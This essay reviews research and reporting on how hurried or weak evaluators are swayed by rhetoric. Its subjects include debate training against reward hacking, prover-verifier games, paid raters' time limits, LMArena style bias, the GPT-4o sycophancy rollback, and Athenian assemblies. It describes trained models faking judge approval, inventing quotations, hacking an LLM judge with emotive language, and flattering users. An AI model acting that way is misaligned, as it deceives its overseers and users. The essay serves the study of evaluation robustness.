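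Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this on competition mathematics. They trained an LLM of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as a judge that stayed unchanged during training. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the test problems. This was slightly more than the larger model solved at the start of training, but the larger model soon overtook it.

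Without a critic, the writer produced a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The writer's reward was the share of favourable votes, so six out of eight earned 0.75. With a critic, a second copy of the model read the solution and responded before the judge voted. The critic's reward was the share of unfavourable votes, or 0.25 in the same example. Both copies could reason privately first, and training updated the model in both roles. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that rewarded the writer for being right.

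At its peak, accuracy on problems held back from training reached 72.63% without a critic, 74.74% with one, and 77.30% when true answers supplied the reward. The critic therefore recovered 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on the judge:

share of gap recovered = (74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 = 0.45

This percentage is less precise than it looks because only one run used true answers. If that run had peaked at 75.85%, the bottom of its confidence interval, the share recovered would be about two thirds. Kenton and colleagues give a probability of 99.87% that debate reaches the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they counted several answers to the same question as independent evidence.

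Without a critic, accuracy fell after its peak even as the reward kept rising, whereas with a critic it stayed near the peak. This difference matters more than the two-point gain because a developer who has no answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and stop training there. For that developer, a method that stays accurate through many more steps is more useful than one that is only briefly as accurate.

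The writer trained without a critic learned some crude tricks. It used authoritative language, skipped steps and claimed that problems were flawed. It also wrote commentary made to look like the judge's or a critic's. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained this fake commentary, and by 60% nearly all of them did. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A person would probably notice fake approval written into a solution, so these particular tricks may not work on human raters.

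Such tricks spread easily because a phrase that sways the judge on one problem will probably sway it on the next, whereas a method for solving one kind of equation may be useless for another. When Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with a fifth of the problems, rewarding true answers led to much more overfitting (the model did well on the training problems but less well on new ones). Rewarding the judge's approval led to less overfitting. A few exploitable questions in a training set could therefore affect a model's answers to many others.

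It is unclear whether the critic has to learn too. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary tests, keeping the critic fixed worked no better than having no critic. But *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reported most of the benefit without optimizing the critic. A model wrote up to 20 solutions to each of ten coding questions, and the researchers selected the one most likely to win the judge's approval. This selection lowered accuracy when there was no critic, and adding a critic removed the effect. Selecting the best critiques as well brought only small gains, which could be due to chance. This evidence is limited because the experiment covered only ten questions and involved no training.

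### Word limits and an extra round

The critic can also learn to exploit the judge's biases. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, critiques had no length limit. They grew much longer and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. If the judge rejects right and wrong solutions alike, neither is rewarded, so training doesn't teach the writer to prefer right ones.

The researchers then penalized critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, which kept critics from winning through length alone. Accuracy changed in a similar way under all three limits. At 150 words, though, the critic became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated. Even 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error in a long proof. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to produce judge hacking unless something restricts the players.

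Instructing the critic to be honest did not restrain it. The usual prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and warned that misleading the judge would be a failure. The critic often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did and behaved just like a critic told to present the strongest case against the solution. Some of its objections identified steps the writer had skipped, but others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

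In a separate test that came close to time pressure, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. The writer without a critic then hacked the judge much faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the writer answer the critic helped further. With both, accuracy on new problems nearly matched what the normal judge achieved with a critic alone. Letting the writer answer made no difference for the normal judge.

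So an evaluator who has less opportunity to think is easier to exploit, and more argument can partly make up for it. This is the closest these training experiments come to comparing hurried and unhurried evaluation. But the restricted judge was probably also worse at mathematics, so the result can't be attributed to susceptibility to rhetoric alone. Training improved the solutions but did not make the arguments about them honest. The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the writer had misread the problem, and the writer replied with capital letters and accusations.

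Training critics to give truthful criticism was hard even when the correct answers were available. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. When they instead rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or the judge may have changed its initial verdict too rarely. A critic that can recognize a wrong answer can still fail to convince the judge that it is wrong.

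Two simpler safeguards did worse than having the judge assess one solution at a time. When the judge was shown two solutions and asked which was better, the writer hacked it faster. When the writer had to set out its solution in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell further, perhaps because the formatting took effort away from the mathematics.

### When the critic exploits the judge

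In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a writer and a critic on school competition mathematics. With a weak judge, their writers became more accurate than a writer trained without a critic, though less accurate than one trained on true answers. But in the version where the critic spoke twice, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, and its verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps.

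The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, repeatedly calling it inadequate or incomplete. It also learned to say at first that a solution appeared correct, then attack it in the final speech, when the writer could no longer reply. The weak judge apparently couldn't withstand these tactics. They also swayed a stronger judge, but more slowly and less.

The critic used emotional language without being instructed to, which suggests that training can find emotional wording that works on an LLM judge. In JUPE, by contrast, emotional rewriting added nothing to the effect of a plausible explanation. The two results are compatible because JUPE's judges saw modest amounts of rhetoric, while this critic could adapt to one judge over many attempts. Wells and colleagues did not compare harsh critiques with calm ones that made the same claims, so the judge may have responded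 instead to the repeated verdict or to the critic having the last word.

The writer probably kept improving while the judge got worse because training compares solutions to the same problem with one another. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of right solutions and 50% of wrong ones, and later only 20% and 5%. It now rejects most right solutions, but they still get a higher reward on average than wrong ones, so training still favors correctness. If the two rates became equal, the judge's approval would no longer teach the writer to be correct. The writer's high accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the judge is sound, and a developer should track false rejections as well as false acceptances.

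The set-up differed from Kenton and colleagues' in several ways that could explain why the critic did more damage.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B |
| Weaker judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, about equal to the writer at first | Llama 3.1 8B, much smaller than the writer |
| Room for improvement | Ample | Little, according to Kenton and colleagues |
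| Longest critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or roughly 575 words |
| Last speaker | Critic, or writer in the extra-round version | Critic |
| Runs | Three without a critic, four with one | One random seed for each version |

Wells and colleagues blame the hacking on the fact that the critic in their debate always gained from a rejection and spoke last. But both were also true of Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, where the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The stronger judge and the shorter critiques therefore seem to matter more, though no experiment has varied them one at a time between the two set-ups.

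Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the difficulty of the task. They say the model Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of the problems, which probably led the researchers to limit its reasoning. When most solutions are right, a critic has few real errors to find and can raise its reward only by inventing some. Wells and colleagues suggest penalizing a critic when the writer exposes a false objection, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They have not shown that either works, and they say fixing one exploit may lead to subtler ones.

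### Training for solutions that are easy to check

A developer can also train a model to write solutions that a weaker evaluator can verify, instead of adding an opponent. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this at the AI company OpenAI with primary-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). Such training may be necessary because when they rewarded a model only for right answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

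The remedy uses two models. The prover, a large model, writes solutions in one of two randomly assigned roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, a much smaller model, and in the "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that convince it. After each round, the researchers use the true answers to train a new verifier on solutions from the earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones. The verifier itself learns to recognize the tricks, whereas in debate training the judge stays fixed and a critic has to point them out.

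Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier, and its mistakes became subtler. The helpful prover gave more right answers, and contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately than in earlier rounds, so solutions that were clearer to a small model were also clearer to people. The sneaky prover's tricks also worked on contractors, who became worse at judging its solutions, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this last result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

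The 45-second limit was the same for everyone, so this experiment doesn't measure the effect of time pressure either. But it suggests that a developer who can't give raters more time may be able to train models whose solutions take less time to check.

Training worked with a verifier that had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but a verifier ten times smaller than that made training unstable. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust in later rounds, possibly because the prover could predict its mistakes. Unlike debate, the method also needs correct answers for training, so it can't be used directly where nobody knows the right answer. A developer would have to hope that clear writing carries over from problems with known answers.

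Training for clarity also lowered accuracy, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The model trained for checkable solutions solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be right. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid this loss by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it, without changing the answer.

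In Kim and Lee's test, the solver alone was right 57.0% of the time and the combined system 56.9%. Their own version of the older method reached only 22.3%. This comparison probably exaggerates the advantage over the older method, because the model in that method could not reason before writing its proof, which they acknowledge may have hurt its performance.

They didn't test whether people could judge the rewritten solutions better, but noted that the solutions became shorter and more structured, which is only a weak sign of success. The solver's answer was wrong for about 43% of the problems, and the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, whether it was right or wrong. A human test would have to measure whether people find the mistakes in the wrong solutions more easily after rewriting, or accept those solutions more readily.

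## Observation of evaluation in use

In the training experiments, researchers knew which answers were right, so they could count the wrong ones that evaluators accepted. Outside the laboratory, researchers often have no correct answers to check against, so they can find out how much time raters have and which outputs people prefer, but usually not whether a given verdict was a mistake. The evidence that raters work in a hurry is therefore much stronger than the evidence that rhetoric misleads them.

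### How long paid raters have

In an early account for Bloomberg, *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, Alba (2023) reported that some contract workers had as little as three minutes to audit an answer from Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini. Internal documents showed the deadlines, so the evidence for them doesn't depend on the workers' memories. The answers covered serious subjects, such as medication doses and state laws, in which the workers had no special expertise. At 250 words a minute, reading two answers of 250 words each takes two minutes, which leaves one minute to check both.

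Google's guidelines also required little checking. Google told raters to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search, and did not require "a rigorous fact check" when they judged helpfulness. One sample answer gave the wrong release year for a Michael Jackson film, which Google classified as a minor error, so a rater could accept such an answer and still be following the guidelines.

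Google replied that some of the workers may have been rating tone and presentation, not accuracy. Collecting such ratings is fine if the developer keeps them separate from accuracy ratings. If it combines them into one score, polished presentation can make up for a wrong answer. Google also said that the ratings did not directly affect its models' output, and Alba's report doesn't show that hurried verdicts made Bard worse.

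More recent accounts describe similar limits. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the trade union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports a survey of 160 American data workers conducted between April and July 2025. Of the 69% who had a target time for each task, more than half thought it was often too short to do the work accurately. One worker checked facts all day with five minutes per task. Another had five minutes to read a text as long as an essay, grade it and write feedback. Some said they received no pay for time beyond the limit.

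We can't infer from these percentages how common the problem is. The organizers recruited people through social media and workers' networks, so those with complaints were probably more likely to respond, and some respondents moderated content instead of rating AI outputs. Time targets are widespread, however. FES, a German political foundation, describes average handling time as one of the most widely used measures in data work and notes that the AI company agrees on it with the supplier. A developer that wants more careful verdicts can therefore negotiate a longer handling time.

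Higher pay has not removed time pressure. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications expert who rated outputs for a leading AI laboratory says the client sharply cut the time per task soon after she started, and she got no pay for tasks that ran over the limit. World Journal's *熱門新兼職「給AI打分數」看似輕鬆簡單*, a Chinese-language article from 2026, describes a biology professor whose piecework took far longer than she had expected. Payment per task gives raters a reason to hurry even without a deadline. Both are individual accounts, but they come from the kind of expert that developers hire to judge what lay raters can't.

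Raters can avoid a short time limit by skipping a task, and more than 60% of those surveyed at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on. Google's contractors once had instructions to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics, according to Android Authority. In late 2024, Google began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood instead, AWU-CWA and TechEquity report. Someone who can't follow the chemistry in an answer can still judge its organization and tone, so this change probably gave presentation more weight in the ratings. Confirming that would require access to the ratings themselves.

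Many raters are also under emotional strain. Bard's raters described themselves as scared and stressed. In the 2025 survey, 70% said their employers had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive material, which could include violence and abuse, and 62% had no mental health support from their employer. Albarracin and Wyer's experiments suggest that mood may influence a distracted rater's verdicts. But reports of distress don't show whether it makes raters stricter or more lenient, or whether it leads them to score persuasive wording higher.

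Companies could answer these questions with tools they already have. Some record the time a rater spends on each task, and one worker in the survey said his employer graded him every week on quality-control tasks. A company could vary the wording and the time limit in such tasks to measure whether rhetoric works better on hurried raters.

### Time for testing before a release

Deadlines also affect the people who test a model for safety before its release. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarizes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and sometimes less than a week for newer models.

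According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper's eight sources said that resources had shrunk along with the testing period and that the short deadlines applied to both staff and outside groups. The cut in resources matters because more people or better software could otherwise make up for a shorter period.

Even so, this evidence is about time pressure, not rhetoric. Safety testers often measure what a model can do, such as whether it can help someone make a biological weapon, and eloquence has little effect on those results. The more likely harm from a short deadline is that testers never try the situation in which the model fails.

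### Public votes at LMArena

Members of the public evaluate chatbots too. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site combines the votes into a ranking. Voters are unpaid and have no deadline, but they also don't have to check the answers before voting.

The site's organizers asked why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so much higher than its reputation suggested, and Anthropic's Claude so much lower. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that the ranking changed when they corrected for length and for Markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type. The organizers concluded that style strongly affects a model's position.

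The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths. The correction adds a term for style:

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + *w* × (style of A − style of B)

A computer program finds the strengths and the weight *w* that together best fit all the votes. It can separate the strengths from *w* because a chatbot's answers vary in length. In this hypothetical example, chatbot A usually writes more than chatbot B.

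| Length of A's answer | Comparisons | A wins |
|---|---|---|
| Twice B's | 70 | 42 |
| Equal to B's | 20 | 10 |
| Half B's | 10 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 56 |

Chatbot A wins 56% of the votes, which would put it about 42 points ahead on the scale used for chess ratings. But its share is 60% when its answer is longer, 50% when the lengths are equal and 40% when its answer is shorter. In the corrected model, length accounts for the whole lead and the two chatbots are equally strong.

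The correction estimates how people would vote if the answers had the same style, not which answers are right. If A's longer answers contain more correct information, voters had a good reason to prefer them, and the correction removes credit that A deserved. It also doesn't adjust for persuasive devices that nobody has measured, such as a confident tone or an invented source. *w* therefore measures how strongly style is associated with votes, but not how many votes were mistakes.

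LMArena, now called Arena, later extended the method in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* by adding the number of emojis and a five-step scale of emotional tone, from very negative to very positive, because newer models seemed more expressive. Arena acknowledges that the analysis is observational and that a positive tone may go together with better answers.

The style-corrected ranking was still in use in 2026. A maintainer updated the published data after andreferretti pointed out, in *Text style control is out of sync*, that Gemini Flash 3.5 was missing. But correcting the ranking doesn't change the votes, so a developer who trains a reward model on the raw votes, as Wen and colleagues did in one experiment, still rewards whatever style the voters liked.

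### The disputed version of Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta entered a model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental on LMArena. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes LMArena's response to the complaints that followed. LMArena said that the model was a version customized "to optimize for human preference", that Meta should have made this clearer, and that Meta had not interpreted the site's rules as LMArena expected. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for public review, promised to add the downloadable version of the model, and changed its rules.

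The voters may have judged the experimental version accurately by their own standards, but it would be a mistake to use their verdict to choose a different model. Still, the episode suggests that a developer can pursue voters' approval as a goal in itself. LMArena did not say in its statement what the customization changed, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from rhetoric rather than more useful answers.

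Developers could also raise a score by testing several variants and choosing the best. In another passage that Willison quotes, researchers who had entered their own model say they learned in late 2024 that a few providers were privately testing several variants. If a developer tests ten equally good variants whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top score will on average be about 15 points above that variant's true level. If the variants also differ in style, choosing the top scorer favors the style that voters prefer, even if nobody at the company set out to please them.

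### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled users' anger, reinforced negative emotions and urged impulsive actions.

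The update included several changes, one of which was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful in general, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably increased it further by favouring agreeable replies.

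In a hypothetical case, a plain reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The plain reply gets the higher total reward if approval has less than about 29% of the weight. Above that, training favours flattery, even though the main signal still ranks the replies correctly.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user can click thumbs-up on advice long before finding out whether it was any good.

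OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the update. The automated test results looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users also tried the model and seemed to like it. That trial recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down, preferences between replies, and usage, so it shared a weakness with the new reward, because flattery that wins approval in training will also win approval in such a trial.

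Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", and some worried about its tone and style, though they did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on these impressions. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The testers were right this time, but one case can't show how reliable such doubts are. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, observes that odd models are common during development and that relying on impressions feels risky. If testers feel uneasy about most updates, their unease is weak evidence about any particular update. To find out how reliable testers' doubts are, a company would have to record them for every update and compare them with what happened later.

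The GPT-4o case is the clearest observational evidence that flattery can win approval in both training and testing. It is weaker evidence that flattery makes people believe false claims, since users may give a thumbs-up only because a reply was pleasant to read. OpenAI also changed several things at once, gave no figures for the effect of each, and described its explanation as an early assessment. Although the update came two weeks after the Financial Times report on shortened testing, OpenAI did not name lack of time as a cause.

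OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials go well.

### Raters with instructions against flattery

By September 2026, OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to rate ChatGPT's replies in real conversations, partly to make the model less sycophantic, according to Cox (2026) in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*. They graded each reply from 1 to 7, and the project also aimed for fewer emojis and more restrained, professional language, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*.

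Punto Informatico's Italian article *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete* describes how raters evaluate replies. The rater sums up in a sentence what the user wanted, compares four replies, identifies at least three points that fit or conflict with the intended behaviour, and justifies the choice in writing. Medical, legal and financial answers without sources receive extra attention.

This differs from a thumbs-up because raters are instructed to count flattery against a reply. But instructions work best against the rhetorical devices they name, and a restrained, professional tone can also make a wrong answer seem trustworthy, as Aristotle's account of the speaker's character would predict. Albarracin and Wyer's experiments suggest that written reasons are also a limited check. Looking at sources tests a reply's merits more directly, if raters have time to open them.

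Some raters may not be using their own judgement. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Another contractor, who had trained models for several firms, admitted to choosing outputs at random or deliberately picking the worst one, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

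Raters who choose at random add errors but favour no particular style. A rater who copies an LLM's verdict may bring in that model's weaknesses, including a tendency to accept wrong answers that come with plausible explanations. A careless click, a copied verdict and a sincere but mistaken judgement can all be recorded as the same approval of a fluent wrong answer. Even a company with an answer key would need to know how the rater worked before it could attribute the error to rhetoric.

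## Historical cases: assemblies that decided in passion

Assemblies have sometimes voted in anger, grief or enthusiasm on matters of life, death and property, and historians have recorded what happened to the rules meant to restrain them. Nobody can rerun such a vote with one rule changed, so historians can't isolate causes as experimenters can. But the emotions were far stronger than any a researcher could arouse, and the voters knew their decisions would affect real people.

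Two of the best-documented cases come from Athens in the fifth century BC. Any adult male citizen could attend the assembly, speak and vote, usually by raising his hand. A council of 500 citizens, chosen by lot, prepared its agenda. The third case comes from 1789, when the deputies of the French National Assembly gave up much of the old social order in one night.

### Mytilene: the same question a day later

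Mytilene, a city on the island of Lesbos, revolted against the Athenian empire in 428 BC and surrendered the next year. According to *The Mitylenian Debate*, an excerpt from Thucydides' history of the war between Athens and Sparta, the Athenians were especially angry because Mytilene had revolted even though it had more independence than other allies, and because an enemy fleet had crossed the sea to help it, which suggested long planning. The assembly voted to kill every adult man in the city and enslave the women and children. It immediately sent a ship with the order to Paches, the Athenian commander there.

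The next day, many citizens were appalled at having condemned a whole city for the acts of the guilty. Mytilene's envoys and their Athenian supporters asked the authorities to reopen the question. The authorities agreed readily because they saw that most citizens wanted another chance to decide.

Cleon, who had carried the first motion, spoke against changing it. He complained that Athenians treated debates as a show, judging whether a plan would work by how wittily its supporters spoke and trusting clever criticism over facts they had seen for themselves. He called them "more like the audience of a rhetorician than the council of a city". He said that anyone who now defended Mytilene must be either overconfident in his eloquence or bribed.

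Cleon's remedy was to stop reopening decisions. He argued that bad laws that never change serve a city better than good laws without authority. This would have preserved a verdict that the assembly had reached in anger, on his own motion. He warned against pity but appealed to anger, asking his listeners to recall as nearly as possible what they had felt when they were under attack. He also objected to the delay because it blunted the injured party's anger.

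Cleon and his opponent, Diodotus, agreed that waiting calms people. Cleon opposed waiting because he thought that fresh anger matched the punishment to the offence, while Diodotus called haste and passion "the two things most opposed to good counsel".

Diodotus also answered the attack on clever speakers. He said that when a speaker is accused of taking bribes, people suspect him if he wins the vote and think him both foolish and dishonest if he loses. Honest advisers then keep quiet, or resort to deceit because nobody believes plain advice. He added that the city punished advisers for bad outcomes but never the citizens who had voted for their proposals. If both suffered equally, he said, the voters would judge more calmly.

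On Mytilene itself, Diodotus argued from Athens' interests and set guilt aside. Cleon wanted the killing to deter other allies. Diodotus replied that people who rebel expect to succeed, so the penalty for failure hardly affects their decision, but it does affect what they do once the revolt is failing. He argued that a city that expects mercy will surrender while it can still pay the costs of the war and future tribute, whereas one that expects death either way will hold out to the end, leaving Athens with a longer siege and a ruined town that can't pay.

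He also thought that the killing would lose Athens its supporters in other cities, where the common people tended to side with Athens against their own oligarchs. If Athens killed Mytilene's common people along with the rebels, the common people elsewhere would have no reason to stay loyal when their leaders revolted.

The two men also disagreed about the facts. Cleon said everyone in Mytilene had joined the revolt. Diodotus said the common people had taken no part and had surrendered the town as soon as they had weapons. The earlier events fit Diodotus's account better, though not perfectly. When the city's leaders armed the people for a last attack on the Athenian besiegers, the people refused to obey and demanded food, and the leaders then surrendered with them. Hunger may have mattered as much as loyalty to Athens.

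Diodotus narrowly won the show of hands. A second ship set out about a day and a night behind the first. Its crew ate at the oars and slept in turns, while the first crew, according to Thucydides, did not hurry on "so horrid an errand". Paches had just read the order and was preparing to carry it out when the second ship arrived.

Debate alone had not been enough to prevent the mistake, though the usual moral is that debate corrected it. Diodotus had also been one of the strongest opponents of the killing at the first meeting, and he had lost. Since both meetings had an opposing speaker, the night between them probably made the difference, by letting anger fade and giving the envoys time to lobby. We don't know whether Diodotus used the same arguments both times, or how close the first vote was.

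Emotion still partly guided the citizens after the night had passed. Remorse had led them to reopen the question, and pity probably moved some of those who voted with Diodotus, even though he had told them not to act on it. His cold argument may have persuaded people who felt no pity, or it may have given people who did a respectable reason for changing their vote, but we can't tell which from the record.

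The speeches are also uncertain evidence. Early in his history, Thucydides says he could not remember speeches word for word, so he had his speakers say what he thought each occasion required, while keeping to the general sense of what they had said. The exchange about haste and rhetoric may therefore be more his work than Cleon's and Diodotus's. The two votes and the two ships are safer evidence, since many Athenians would have remembered them.

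Mytilene got a second hearing because its envoys happened to be in Athens, the officials were willing, and the order took days to travel, not because any rule provided for one. The correction was also incomplete. Diodotus had asked for a calm trial of the men Paches had sent to Athens as ringleaders, but on Cleon's motion the Athenians executed them, a little over a thousand people. They also demolished Mytilene's walls, took its ships and divided most of the land on Lesbos among Athenian shareholders.

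### The generals of Arginusae

Twenty-one years later, in 406 BC, an Athenian fleet defeated the Spartans near the Arginusae islands. Athenian sailors from wrecked ships were left in the water, a storm followed, and many drowned. The assembly dismissed the eight generals who had commanded the fleet, and six of them came home to face it.

Xenophon describes two meetings in *Hellenica*, his continuation of Thucydides' history. At the first, a captain named Theramenes accused the generals of failing to rescue the men. As proof that they alone were responsible, he produced a letter in which they blamed only the storm. The generals had less time to speak than the law prescribed. They replied that they had gone after the enemy and had assigned the rescue to several captains, including Theramenes himself. They said they would not accuse him in return, because the storm had made a rescue impossible.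 Their pilots and other shipmates supported them.

The generals were close to winning, and many citizens offered to stand bail for them. But it was too dark to count hands, so the assembly postponed the decision and asked the Council to propose a form of trial.

The adjournment may have led to the generals' deaths. It was followed by the Apaturia, a festival when families gathered by clan. Xenophon says that Theramenes and his supporters arranged for many people to attend the next meeting in mourning clothes, with shaven heads, pretending to be relatives of the dead, and that they bribed Callixeinus to accuse the generals in the Council. An older history on the website Ellopos gives a more innocent account, in which real families missed their dead at a usually cheerful festival and public feeling hardened against the generals.

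On either account, the interval between hearings made the voters more emotional, whereas the night after the vote on Mytilene had calmed them. The Athenians had spent that night thinking about the people they were about to kill, but they spent the festival among grieving families. Delay gives the first emotion time to fade, but what people feel next depends on what they see and hear in the meantime.

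At the second meeting, the Council presented a motion drafted by Callixeinus. He wrote that the people had already heard both sides, so they should vote at once on all the generals together. Each tribe would have one urn for "guilty" and another for "not guilty", which may have let bystanders see how a man voted. The penalty would be death and loss of property.

Then a survivor came forward. He said that he had escaped by floating on a meal-tub, and that the drowning men had told him to report that the generals had not picked up the city's bravest defenders. His testimony was powerful, but everyone agreed that the men had been left in the water. The dispute was over whether the storm had prevented a rescue and, if it had not, who was at fault.

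Athenian law offered several ways to stop the motion, and the generals' supporters tried them:

- **A challenge to an illegal motion.** Euryptolemus, a relative of one general, and several others summoned Callixeinus to answer for an unlawful proposal. Most of the crowd shouted that it was monstrous to stop the people from doing as they wished. A citizen named Lyciscus then moved that the challengers should share the generals' verdict unless they withdrew the summons, and they withdrew it.
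- **Refusal by the presiding officials.** Some members of the committee that chaired the meeting would not put an illegal motion to the vote. Callixeinus threatened them with the same charge, and all of them gave in except Socrates, the philosopher. His refusal did not stop the vote.
- **Separate trials.** Euryptolemus proposed trying each general individually, with time for the accusers, the defence and the vote.

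In Xenophon's account, Euryptolemus did not ask for leniency when he defended his proposal. One of the laws he offered to use required the accused to plead in chains, and those convicted under it were thrown into a pit to die. He even suggested trying his own relative first. He asked the voters what fear was making them hurry, since a lawful trial would leave them just as free to punish the guilty. If they killed an innocent man, he warned, regret would be no use. He added that they had once allowed Aristarchus a day for his defence, even though Aristarchus had helped to overthrow the democracy and then betrayed a fort to the enemy.

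His account of the battle also shows why separate trials mattered. After the victory, Diomedon wanted the whole fleet to rescue survivors, while Erasinides wanted everyone to sail against the enemy. Thrasyllus proposed leaving some ships behind for the rescue and sending the rest against the enemy. The generals assigned 47 ships to pick up the crews of 12 wrecks. Another general was himself on a disabled ship and needed rescue. If any of the generals were guilty, they were not all guilty of the same thing, but a single vote did not let the assembly convict one and acquit another.

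The assembly first voted for separate trials. Then a citizen named Menecles objected under oath, the assembly voted again, and the Council's motion won. The translator, Carleton Brownson, notes that the objection should legally have suspended the matter, but it apparently did not. The assembly condemned all eight generals, and Athens executed the six in custody.

Here a second vote undid a good decision. Unlike the second vote on Mytilene, it apparently came within the same meeting, so voters had no night to reflect, and Xenophon mentions no new evidence. He does not explain why the result changed. Some voters may have given way to pressure. If the first show of hands was close, a second count could have reversed the result even if few people changed their minds.

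The assembly rejected separate trials, so they never had a chance to work. The legal challenge failed because the crowd it was meant to restrain could threaten the people who brought it, and nobody outside the meeting protected them. Socrates showed that an official could refuse, but a single committee member had no veto.

Soon afterwards, the Athenians regretted the executions and voted to bring complaints against those who had deceived the people, including Callixeinus. He and four others escaped before trial. Callixeinus later returned to Athens, where everyone hated him, and died of starvation. As Diodotus had complained, the voters held their advisers responsible but not themselves. Fear of punishment might make future speakers more careful, but it doesn't give voters a reason to take more care.

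The Athenians' regret also doesn't prove that every general was innocent. Xenophon often criticizes the Athenian democracy, and his story of hired mourners fits that criticism. The safer conclusion is that the assembly could not have known who was guilty from the hearing it allowed, even if the mourners were real and some generals had been negligent.

### The night of 4 August 1789

In France, the passion was partly generous. In the summer of 1789, the deputies were meeting at Versailles to write a constitution while peasants across the country attacked noble property. According to *4 August Decrees*, a page from the Center for History and New Media (CHNM) at George Mason University, reports of several thousand peasant actions had reached Paris. Peasants owed their lords payments called feudal dues and paid the Church a share of the harvest, called the tithe.

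In *The night of August 4, 1789*, Elster (2007) reconstructs how the deputies came to give up feudal privileges. On the evening of 3 August, they considered repression, and the next evening a committee returned with a draft along those lines. Then the Vicomte de Noailles argued for concessions. One deputy after another rose to renounce a privilege, and the assembly voted unanimously to abolish feudalism.

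Jon Elster, a political theorist, finds four motives in the memoirs and letters of the time:

- **Fear.** Some deputies feared for their estates in the provinces, and others feared what crowds in Paris would do to anyone who opposed reform.
- **Self-interest.** Deputies were most generous with what they did not own. Noailles proposed ending feudal dues, from which he had no income, but left alone the royal pensions on which he depended.
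- **Enthusiasm.** Deputies competed to appear unselfish, and each feared seeming less generous than the others.
- **Spite.** When a bishop proposed abolishing exclusive hunting rights, a duke reportedly told his neighbours that he would take the bishop's tithe in return, and proposed abolishing that.

Nobody can say how much each motive contributed, and some of the best stories come from nobles who lost out in the reforms. But the assembly was clearly less united than its unanimous vote suggested. Many of those present disapproved, and Mirabeau, one of the assembly's leading figures, had stayed away because he foresaw what would happen and did not want to risk his popularity by opposing it.

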